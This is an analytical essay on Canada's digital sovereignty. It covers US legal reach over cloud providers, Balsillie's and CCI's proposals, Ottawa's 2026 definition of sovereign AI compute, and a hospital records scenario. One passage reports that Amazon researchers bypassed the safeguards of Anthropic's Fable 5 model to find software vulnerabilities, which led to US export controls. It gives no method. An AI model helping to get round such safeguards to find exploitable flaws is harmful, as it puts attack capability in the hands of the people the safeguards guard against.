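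American providers usually offer data residency, meaning storage inside a given country, as protection. At a French Senate inquiry into public purchasing on 10 June 2025, senators asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, whether he could guarantee under oath that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without French approval. According to PPC Land, he conceded that he could not, even for data in European data centres. The Sénat's *Convocation* (2025) lists Carniaux and Pierre Lagarde, the company's technical director for the public sector, as witnesses. In ActuIA's account, the company's representatives said, "If we are compelled, we provide the data."

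That answer also applies to Canada, because a Microsoft server in Toronto is subject to the same American law as one in Paris. Storing data in Canada still has some value, since it puts the equipment within reach of Canadian courts and inspectors, but the company that runs the server remains under American jurisdiction. The French government has since announced that it will stop using Zoom and Microsoft Teams by 2027.

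Microsoft replies that such demands are rare, and its published figures support this. In the second half of 2025, it received 190 police requests worldwide for the data of enterprise customers, which are mostly organisations with more than 50 user accounts. It had to hand over content in 45 cases, 31 of them to American authorities. Only three non-American customers with data stored outside the United States had content handed to American police this way, after five in each of the two previous half-years. Eleven of these thirteen customers were outside the European Union, so some may have been Canadian. In the first half of 2024, Microsoft received 5,560 American demands for consumer data, of which 52 were warrants for content stored abroad.

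An American warrant is therefore very unlikely to reach a Canadian business's files. The Canadian government has more reason to worry, though the CLOUD Act may not be the main threat. A warrant requires evidence of a crime, so it is poorly suited to obtaining another government's negotiating papers. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act is better suited to that. Since 2008 it has let American intelligence agencies collect foreigners' communications from American providers, with a court approving the programme each year rather than each target. Microsoft reports national security orders separately, so the thirteen cases do not include them.

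### Nineteen days without Fable

In June 2026 Canadians lost an American service on Washington's order. Anthropic, an American AI developer, had released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations for defending their computer systems. Canada's government had gained access to the Mythos line only days earlier, through the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security.

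On Friday 12 June, the US government placed both models under export controls, which barred all foreign nationals from using them, inside or outside the United States. Rieger (2026) reported in *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models puts control over AI* that the ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, the company shut off both models for everyone, including Americans.

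Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic then tested weaker models and found that several could identify the same flaws, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. It trained a new filter anyway, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that officials had spent the time ensuring the model's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026).

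Fable became available again worldwide on 1 July, after nineteen days. Some American organisations were approved to use Mythos again from 26 June, but on 2 July *Canadians can once again access Anthropic’s Fable after US lifts ban* (Riehl, 2026) reported that it was still unclear whether Canadian organisations had regained access to Mythos.

Balsillie does not appear to have commented publicly on the Anthropic shutdown. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Toronto AI company Cohere, called it a "massive wake-up call", though his company sells a competing product. Carney compared it to the links between banks that spread the 2008 financial crisis. In *Canada's Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis* (Stan, 2026), Carney attributes the problem to "over-reliance on certain models" and blames nobody.

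Using several models, as Carney's diagnosis suggests, would help if one company failed. It would help much less against an export order, because the same department in Washington could stop three American models as easily as one. A Canadian organisation that had downloaded a model such as Kimi could keep running it on its own computers whatever Washington ordered, but it would rely on a Chinese developer for improvements.

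The interruption did little damage in Canada. Fable had been out for only three days, so hardly anyone could have built a business around it, and the order didn't affect Anthropic's older models. The order wasn't aimed at Canada, but the way it happened should trouble Canadians. It came on a Friday evening with no detailed explanation, and the Canadian government had no say in it. If a similar order cut off email or hospital records for nineteen days, it would be a national emergency.

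American sanctions can have a similar effect on one person. A witness under US sanctions told an inquiry by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, that American companies had to close all accounts held by a sanctioned person. According to the Assemblée's record, the sanctions also cut off ordinary means of payment, which the witness had not expected.

Washington could put pressure on Canada by threatening to cut off its cloud services, even if it never did so. Beaumier thought the United States might never ban particular digital services in Canada, and American cloud companies would certainly fight an order for every foreign customer to leave. But Canada dropped its digital services tax in 2025 to avoid tariffs that Trump had only threatened, and a government that runs on American software has to consider that the next threat could involve that software.

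### Who profits from Canadian research

Balsillie says much more about lost value. His fullest recent statement was an October 2025 talk in Ottawa at a conference of the Ditchley Foundation, a British forum on international affairs. *Tech is wreaking 'catastrophic costs,' Jim Balsillie warns* (Dawson, 2025) is based on notes obtained before the talk, so his actual wording may have differed. According to the notes, publicly funded Canadian research built the foundations of the AI boom, yet Canada is absent from the list of the world's top 100 patent holders. He put the cost of having no national data strategy and few intellectual property programmes at around $100 billion a year.

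The National Post's report gives no calculation for the $100 billion, which would be about 3% of Canada's GDP. Balsillie later said Canada had lost a trillion dollars a year by growing more slowly than the United States. If both figures are right, the missing strategies explain only about a tenth of that loss.

Balsillie's account of AI's history is sounder. In 2013 Google bought DNNresearch, reportedly for US$44 million, and employed its founders. The three University of Toronto researchers had formed the company after their image-recognition program beat its rivals by a wide margin. Their technique later became the basis for products worth far more than Google had paid.

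Patents were only a small part of what Canada lost in 2013, however. The researchers had published their method, so anyone in Canada could use it, and Google was mostly paying for the three researchers themselves. Jim Hinton has written about the growing number of foreign companies that own AI patents filed by Canadians, but National Magazine gives no figures, and Hinton is not a fully independent source because he holds a post at Balsillie's think tank.

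Canadian economists and officials have a better explanation for the DNNresearch sale than Balsillie does. They often say that Canada has "weak receptors", meaning too few companies able to turn research into products. Balsillie calls this a myth. He says "there's nothing to receive", because nobody filed for the patents or because universities had already promised them to multinationals. But DNNresearch's founders were free to sell to a Canadian buyer, and none seems to have made an offer. The other reported bidders were Microsoft, Baidu and DeepMind, then a small British company.

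Balsillie calls data a "factor of production", like labour or machinery, and says Canada has no strategy for making it one. A platform with millions of Canadian users can learn from their searches and purchases, improve its service, and attract more users, while a Canadian newcomer starts with no such data. Data isn't used up the way oil is, so Canada loses most when the platform refuses to share it. A rule letting users take their records to a competitor could address that without changing who owns the platform.

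### "Human commodification"

The Ditchley speech drew attention mostly for its moral accusation. Balsillie described a "new era of human commodification" in which companies capture people's experiences, choices and even thoughts and feed them to manipulative algorithms. He blamed this for a mental health crisis, polarisation, misinformation and the erosion of democracy, and said it violates fundamental human rights. Balsillie (2024) had already raised the idea in notes for a United Nations talk, citing a US Senate committee's warning from fifty years earlier that behaviour modification technologies would undermine self-determination.

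Balsillie blames the advertising business model. Companies that sell advertising earn more when people stay on longer, and he says they hold people's attention "principally by triggering negative emotion". BlackBerry users joked about being addicted to their "CrackBerry", but he told the Canada School that they paid a flat fee and RIM earned nothing extra if they stayed on longer.

The evidence for harm is more mixed than Balsillie suggests in his speech. The economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid Americans to leave Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. The people who left became slightly happier and less polarised on political issues, but knew less about the news. When Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one for three months around the 2020 election, they found no measurable change in polarisation. These experiments were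 short, and neither could measure the effect of a decade of social media on a whole society. They give some support to Balsillie's concern, but too little to justify the word "catastrophic".

Balsillie had made the same case against a Google sister company, Sidewalk Labs, which won the right in 2017 to plan a sensor-filled "smart city" district on Toronto's waterfront, a project that involved all three levels of government. He campaigned against it with Shoshana Zuboff, his former Harvard professor and the author of *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*. He told the Canada School that the plan would "privatize government" and that it drove out Canadian companies that were among the world's best in the field. Sidewalk Labs proposed in 2018 that an independent trust should control data from public places, so National Magazine overstates the case when it writes that the deal would have given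 Google ownership of all the data. Many critics, however, did not trust the proposed arrangement. The company withdrew in 2020, before building the district, citing the economic uncertainty of the pandemic.

In Toronto, Balsillie could object to both the surveillance and the foreign owner, but the two problems don't always occur together. A Canadian social network funded by advertising would have the same reasons as an American one to track its users and keep them scrolling. Canadian ownership would make it easier for a Canadian regulator to enforce an order against the company, but someone would still have to write the rules. Balsillie's Centre for Digital Rights has helped pay for a British Columbia court case about political parties and privacy that does not target any American company.

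## What would Balsillie build instead, and would it work?

Balsillie has scattered his proposals over interviews and speeches, and he seldom says what they would cost. He made the best known to Bloomberg in December 2025, days after the Trump administration published its National Security Strategy. He described the moment as "an urgent, urgent, urgent time", according to Tech Newsday's *Ex-BlackBerry CEO urges Canada to fortify digital sovereignty* (2025), and called for a sovereign cloud to hold Canadians' personal information, health records and financial data. A sovereign cloud is one that a country owns, runs and legally controls, though people disagree about how much of that a service needs to qualify. He also wanted Ottawa to treat data as a strategic national asset and to put domestic firms ahead of foreign investment, Dobby (2025) reported in *Ex-BlackBerry CEO Urges Canada to Shield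 Itself From 'Trump Doctrine'*.

It isn't clear what treating data as an asset would involve, but provinces could, for example, start with health records. Their public health systems hold decades of records on nearly every resident. Companies that develop medical AI want such records, and a province could charge for access or ask for a share of the resulting patents. But Balsillie also regards privacy as a right and attacked a federal bill for putting profit ahead of it, so he would have to explain which uses of their records patients could refuse.

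### Standards, shared buying and patents

Technical standards get little attention in the Canadian debate, and Balsillie is right to bring them up. A standard is a shared specification, like the one that lets any phone join any Wi-Fi network. If it includes a method that one company has patented, every manufacturer that follows the standard owes that company a royalty. Qualcomm, an American chip designer, collects more than US$5 billion a year in licence fees, mostly for cellular patents.

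Balsillie told the Canada School of Public Service that when Trump pulled out of 66 international organisations, he stayed in three that set standards: the ITU, the IEC and ISO. He got the details wrong, because the United States stayed in many other bodies too, and a private American institute holds the US seats at ISO and the IEC, so Trump had no membership there to give up. Balsillie's proposal to send engineers to standards committees would cost far less than building data centres, but the engineers would need patented inventions to bring with them.

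He also wants large Canadian buyers of technology to act together. At RIM he met councils of chief information officers in the United States and Europe who agreed on their requirements and then bought "as a kind of a pack", and he found nothing like them in Canada. His Digital Governance Council is supposed to fill that gap. A small supplier can build one product for fifty hospitals that share a specification, but it may go broke bidding on fifty different ones. The danger is that an established company gets its own product written into the shared specification, leaving all fifty hospitals dependent on it.

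On patents from publicly funded research, Balsillie describes the failure in more detail than the remedy. One model is American law, which since 1980 has let universities own federally funded inventions but generally requires a company that wants an exclusive licence to sell the product in the United States to make it there. A similar Canadian condition would address part of his complaint about battery research. But it would also drive away some companies that fund university laboratories in return for rights, and it would not cover methods that researchers publish openly, as many AI researchers do.

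His proposals rest on the view that Canada should copy what the United States does and ignore what it says. "America talks Jeffersonian but rules Hamiltonian," he joked, contrasting Thomas Jefferson's small government with Alexander Hamilton's use of the state to build up industry. He said Canada does the reverse. He makes American policy sound more coordinated than it is. In June 2026, for example, Washington's export controls on Anthropic's models shut down an American company's best product for nineteen days. The United States can also recover from more mistakes, because it has a huge home market and a military that buys technology on a scale Canada can't match. The Dutch and German councils he mentions are probably better models for a country of Canada's size.

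### What CCI and Ruffolo want

CCI has published fuller plans than Balsillie, its chair, has. Its report *A Mandate to Innovate*, which Digital Journal covered in May 2025, made recommendations for departments from defence to health. CCI wanted an independent innovation agency staffed by experts and a push to compete with the United States for talent and investment. It also wanted the government to become "the world's best customer for homegrown innovators", as Entrevestor quoted it.

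The group wrote to Ottawa again in December, according to Corporate Knights' *Canada’s innovators have a plan for a more sovereign economy*. It asked the government to pursue new export markets, build more technology into exports of resources, energy and food, and promote Canadian platforms. It also wanted industry advisory groups to help guide trade negotiations. Patrick Searle, CCI's chief executive, said the alternative was to become "a vassal state to global tech giants". Searle also argued in the Bloomberg article for using public procurement to support sovereignty. That week the industry minister, Mélanie Joly, said she was reviewing economic security policy, including the law on large foreign investments, as Osman (2025) noted in *Innovation industry group calls for urgent response to Trump’s national security strategy*.

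CCI's other founder, John Ruffolo, has a separate plan to make anyone selling digital services in Canada host them there and pay corporate income tax. He would spend the revenue on Canadian firms in AI, financial technology, cybersecurity and health. Sellers could own or lease their servers, so Amazon could comply with data centres it already runs in Canada. Ruffolo cites Washington's treatment of TikTok as a precedent, but it is an odd one. TikTok was already storing new American users' data on Oracle's servers in the United States when Congress passed a law in 2024 forcing its sale. Congress cared about who controlled the company, which Ruffolo's plan doesn't address.

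### Ottawa defines "sovereign"

The federal government started paying for domestic computing before Trump returned to office. In December 2024 it launched a C$2 billion Sovereign AI Compute Strategy, and a day later it promised the first award, up to C$240 million for the Toronto AI company Cohere (Government of Canada's *Deputy Prime Minister announces $240 million for Cohere* (2024)). The money covers about a third of a C$725 million project. Cohere will be the main tenant of a data centre in Cambridge, Ontario, that CoreWeave builds and operates, according to the federal industry department (ISED's *Strategic Response Fund*).

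In *Canada's AI data centre push isn't about sovereignty*, a post on a blog critical of the data centre boom, Shannon (2026) complains that the subsidy will end up with CoreWeave, an American company. An internal department document Shannon cites suggests that CoreWeave got the work because its deal with Nvidia gives it early access to new chips. That was a sensible reason to choose CoreWeave if Ottawa wanted Cohere to have good computers quickly, but the choice did little to reduce Canada's reliance on American companies.

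Evan Solomon, the AI minister, now uses a comparison much like Balsillie's landlord and tenant. At a Montreal conference in September 2026, he said that a country that doesn't build its own AI will have to "rent" it from its neighbours (Reynolds, 2026, *Build out artificial intelligence here or ‘rent’ from neighbours, AI minister says*). On 26 November he supported this argument by changing the rules of the AI Compute Access Fund, which helps smaller Canadian companies pay for computing power.

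To count as sovereign under the new rules, a provider must be a Canadian-incorporated company with "ultimate Canadian ownership and decision-making authority", run its computing infrastructure in Canada, and process and store data there. The fund pays up to 80% of a customer's bill from such a provider, and up to 50% if the customer uses a foreign company's Canadian subsidiary. Before the new rules, both qualified for 67%, as McIntyre (2026) explained in *Ottawa just gave its clearest definition yet of sovereign AI*.

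The gap between the two rates means a Canadian provider could charge two and a half times as much as an American subsidiary without the startup paying more. A startup that buys C$1 million of computing from an American subsidiary pays C$500,000. If a Canadian provider charged C$2.5 million for the same computing, the startup would still pay C$500,000, but the public's share would rise from C$500,000 to C$2 million. Competition among Canadian providers should keep prices well below C$2.5 million, if there are enough of them.

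The fund is still fairly small. It has C$1 billion in total and has committed more than C$118 million to 89 companies, according to Riehl (2026), *Feds will now pay 80 percent of costs*. Its latest call for applications is for health and life sciences projects.

Balsillie and CCI don't appear to have responded publicly to the definition, but the Canadian Shield Institute, which Balsillie funds, welcomed it. Its managing director, Vass Bednar, called it "the clearest definition we've seen", and the institute wants Ottawa to apply similar criteria to federal contracts generally. The government's first big award under the strategy went to a project that would not qualify as sovereign by that standard.

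### Why a Canadian owner may not be enough

Michael Geist thinks the definition falls short of the government's own standard. Shared Services Canada divides digital sovereignty into three parts: freedom to choose technology without relying too heavily on foreign vendors, protection from foreign interference in operating it, and control over data under national law. In *The Three Branches of Digital Sovereignty*, Geist (2026) finds the new rules strongest on the first two, although nobody has defined "decision-making authority".

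Balsillie sees the problem as control over data. The CLOUD Act applies when the United States has jurisdiction over a provider and the provider controls the data, regardless of who owns the company. A Canadian-owned provider with a data centre in Virginia could therefore receive an American order for files in Toronto. Canadian courts make similar demands of foreign companies. In 2025 an Ontario judge upheld an order requiring the French company OVHcloud to give data it held overseas to Canadian police.

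Geist's objection is correct, and it creates an awkward choice for Balsillie. The Treasury Board, which sets rules for federal departments, says the government has full legal control of a service only if it runs the service itself or the provider operates entirely under Canadian jurisdiction. But Balsillie wants Canadian companies to sell to the world, and a cloud provider that did well in the United States would fail that test, as RIM would have. A provider could reduce the problem by putting its American business in a subsidiary that cannot open Canadian files, though a judge might still scrutinize who really controls those files.

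Nationality is also a crude guide. Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of a German retail group, is looking into computing capacity in Canada, according to Hemmadi (2026), in *Cohere’s new backer Schwarz Digits is exploring compute capacity in Canada*. Under the new definition its customers would get the same 50% as Amazon's. A German provider with no American business might protect Canadian data better than a Canadian one with an office in New York. (Schwarz isn't quite that provider, since it owns Lidl, which has supermarkets in the United States.)

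### A hospital's records

Suppose an Ontario hospital keeps its patients' records with a cloud provider and uses an AI model to summarise them for doctors. If it uses an American provider's data centre near Toronto, Canadian privacy law applies to the records, but the provider must also comply with American warrants and any American order to stop service.

The hospital could move to a Canadian-owned provider that has no American business but uses Nvidia chips and American database software. American investigators would then have to ask Canada for help under a treaty, which would involve a Canadian judge. Washington could block new chips and software updates, but most installed machines would keep working, so the hospital would have months or years to adapt. The hospital would lose both protections if the AI model ran on its American developer's servers. Every request for a summary would send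 patient notes to an American company, and an order like the one in June 2026 would cut off the summaries.

To avoid that, the provider has to run the model on its own machines. It can use an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, or license one from a company such as Cohere. Cohere has American offices, but it has no patient records to hand over if its software sends nothing back.

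| Risk | American provider, servers in Canada | Canadian-owned provider, US chips and software, US-hosted model | Canadian-owned provider running an open-weight or Canadian model itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| American order for records | Provider must comply | Stored records need Canada's help; notes sent to the model do not | Needs Canada's help, unless the provider has American business |
| Washington stops the service | Records and AI both stop | Records stay available; AI stops | Both keep running |
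| Washington blocks chips or updates | Provider may lose them too | Equipment gradually ages | Equipment gradually ages |
| Money leaving Canada | Most of the fees | Payments for chips, software and the model | Payments for chips and software |
| Hackers and breakdowns | Remain, with a large security staff | Remain, probably with a smaller staff | Remain, and someone must also test and update the model |

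The last row may matter most to patients. In October 2023 a ransomware attack crippled five hospitals in southwestern Ontario that got their computer systems from a non-profit they had set up themselves. No warrant served on Microsoft has ever caused comparable disruption at a Canadian hospital. A sovereign provider with worse security could easily leave patients less safe, so a hospital should ask about backups and past breaches as well as ownership.

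### Size, chips and models

Tech Policy Press notes in an article on sovereign clouds that Canadian cloud companies can't yet meet the country's demand and that expanding them would be very expensive. Canada has about 300 megawatts of AI data centre capacity. The November 2026 budget promised to help Canadian AI companies get access to another 500 megawatts.

The plan is meant to solve a credit problem. Lenders want a data centre to have long-term customers before they finance it, and developers would rather sign a rich foreign company than a startup that may not exist in three years. Ottawa would group startups together and guarantee their purchases, as Scott (2026) explains in *Canadian tech sees promise in federal government’s 500-MW sovereign AI compute pledge*. This costs the public little if the startups thrive, but if they fail, taxpayers may have to pay for computers that nobody is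 using.

The telecom company Bell has announced a C$50 billion buildout centred on a 1.2-gigawatt data centre in Saskatchewan. At the same cost per megawatt, 500 megawatts would come to about C$21 billion, ten times the budget of the original compute strategy. Private investors would provide most of the money, but at that cost Canada can't own everything at once.

Hardly anyone with a stake in the matter proposes that Canada should control everything. Potter (2026) reports in *Canada's AI sovereignty question is a supply chain question* that John Weigelt of Microsoft and Michael Pelosi of Cohere both said in September that Canada should decide which parts of AI it must control. An essay in Policy Options (2026) calls for "trusted hybrid sovereignty", in which Canada would use allied cloud giants for scale but keep legal control and the right to audit them. Microsoft would benefit if Canada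 accepted its cloud, and Cohere if Canada insisted on a Canadian model, but their advice is still good. Balsillie's list of health, financial and personal data is narrower than "everything", but personal data alone covers most of what Canadian businesses keep in the cloud. His proposal would be stronger if he ranked the three categories.

The hybrid idea is weakest on "legal control". A contract can let Ottawa inspect an American company's servers, but it can't release the company from an American court order. The hybrid makes sense for weather data or public websites, but much less for cabinet papers.

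Chips are harder to replace than data centres. Geist accepts that reliance on foreign chips is "largely unavoidable", and Shannon adds that Nvidia's chips depend on its own programming system, CUDA, which makes switching expensive. Tenstorrent, a chip designer founded in Toronto, is lobbying Ottawa for sovereign AI contracts, but it too relies on foreign factories. Stockpiling spare parts and writing software that runs on more than one kind of chip would help somewhat. Still, a country that can keep its hospitals running for several years after an embargo is much better off than one that can be cut off suddenly.

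A model that a Canadian provider can run itself may be weaker than the newest ones that American companies sell over the internet. How much this matters depends on the job. When Anthropic tested weaker models in June, several, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could identify the same software flaws as Fable 5. Summarising a patient's chart probably doesn't need the newest model either, but defending the hospital's network against attackers who have it might. Canada would also have to rely on Chinese and American companies to keep giving their models away.

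Cohere sells AI to businesses and isn't competing to build the most powerful model. Its co-founder Nick Frosst told reporters in 2025 that his mantra was "ROI, not AGI", meaning a return on investment instead of smarter-than-human machines, The Logic reported. Ottawa signed a memorandum with Cohere that August to improve the government's internal AI services (Government of Canada's *Canada partners with Cohere to accelerate world-leading artificial intelligence*, 2025). It has since agreed to invest up to $1.6 billion in the company at a valuation of $35.7 billion, according to a later headline by McIntyre. That investment would buy less than 5% of Cohere, too little to stop a sale.

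Cohere is also becoming less Canadian. It is merging with Germany's Aleph Alpha, with Schwarz Digits as a major backer, and its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, warned Europeans in June that they faced "total irrelevance" without sovereign technology (AFP's *Europe risks 'total irrelevance' without sovereign tech*, 2026). A partnership with Germany gives Cohere more customers and money than Canada could alone, but Canada's best-known AI company will answer partly to German owners, which is a loss under Balsillie's theory.

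### Retaliation, and who gets the money

Favouring Canadian providers will annoy Washington. In December 2025 The Hill Times' *Trump's new national security strategy raises alarms* predicted "little tolerance" for policies that run against American commercial interests, and American trade officials have since attacked the federal cloud plan. CUSMA's digital rules don't cover government purchasing, but Trump has threatened tariffs whether or not Canada broke a rule. Balsillie's side can reply that Canada gave up its digital services tax and its streaming payments and got tariffs anyway. This is a reasonable argument for using Canadian providers for sensitive government data, where the benefit is clear, but a weaker one for subsidising every Canadian software company that applies.

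Many of those companies belong to CCI, which represents more than 150 of them. They would gain from procurement preferences, and through the advisory groups CCI wants, they could also help shape the trade deals that protect those preferences. Balsillie describes CCI as working "only for Canadian companies for Canada's benefit", but a policy that helps a software company may not help the hospital that has to buy its product. The usual protections are open bidding among Canadian firms, published prices, and contracts that end if the product doesn't work. Ottawa's October security policy put economic security at the centre of innovation decisions, and innovators reasonably want to know who will own the technology Ottawa pays for (Kervin, 2026, *What Canada’s new security policy means for innovators*).

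Critics on the left doubt that Canadian ownership would help most Canadians. Lee (2026), in *Do Neoliberals Dream of AI Growth?*, calls Carney's AI strategy a form of trickle-down economics, in which public money supports private companies and workers wait for benefits that never arrive. Lee expects the strategy to strengthen both American technology giants and Canada's telecom oligopoly. The essay is about Carney's policies, but its point about telecoms also applies to Balsillie's. Bell and Telus are among the few Canadian-owned companies big enough to run a national cloud, so a rule based on ownership could send much of the money to the kind of "monopolistic supplier" Balsillie complains about.

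Ottawa could instead own and run the most sensitive part of the cloud. That would keep the profits public and meet the Treasury Board's test for full legal control. But the government would have to run large computer systems well, and the Phoenix payroll system, which began underpaying and overpaying thousands of public servants in 2016, is a reason to doubt that it could.
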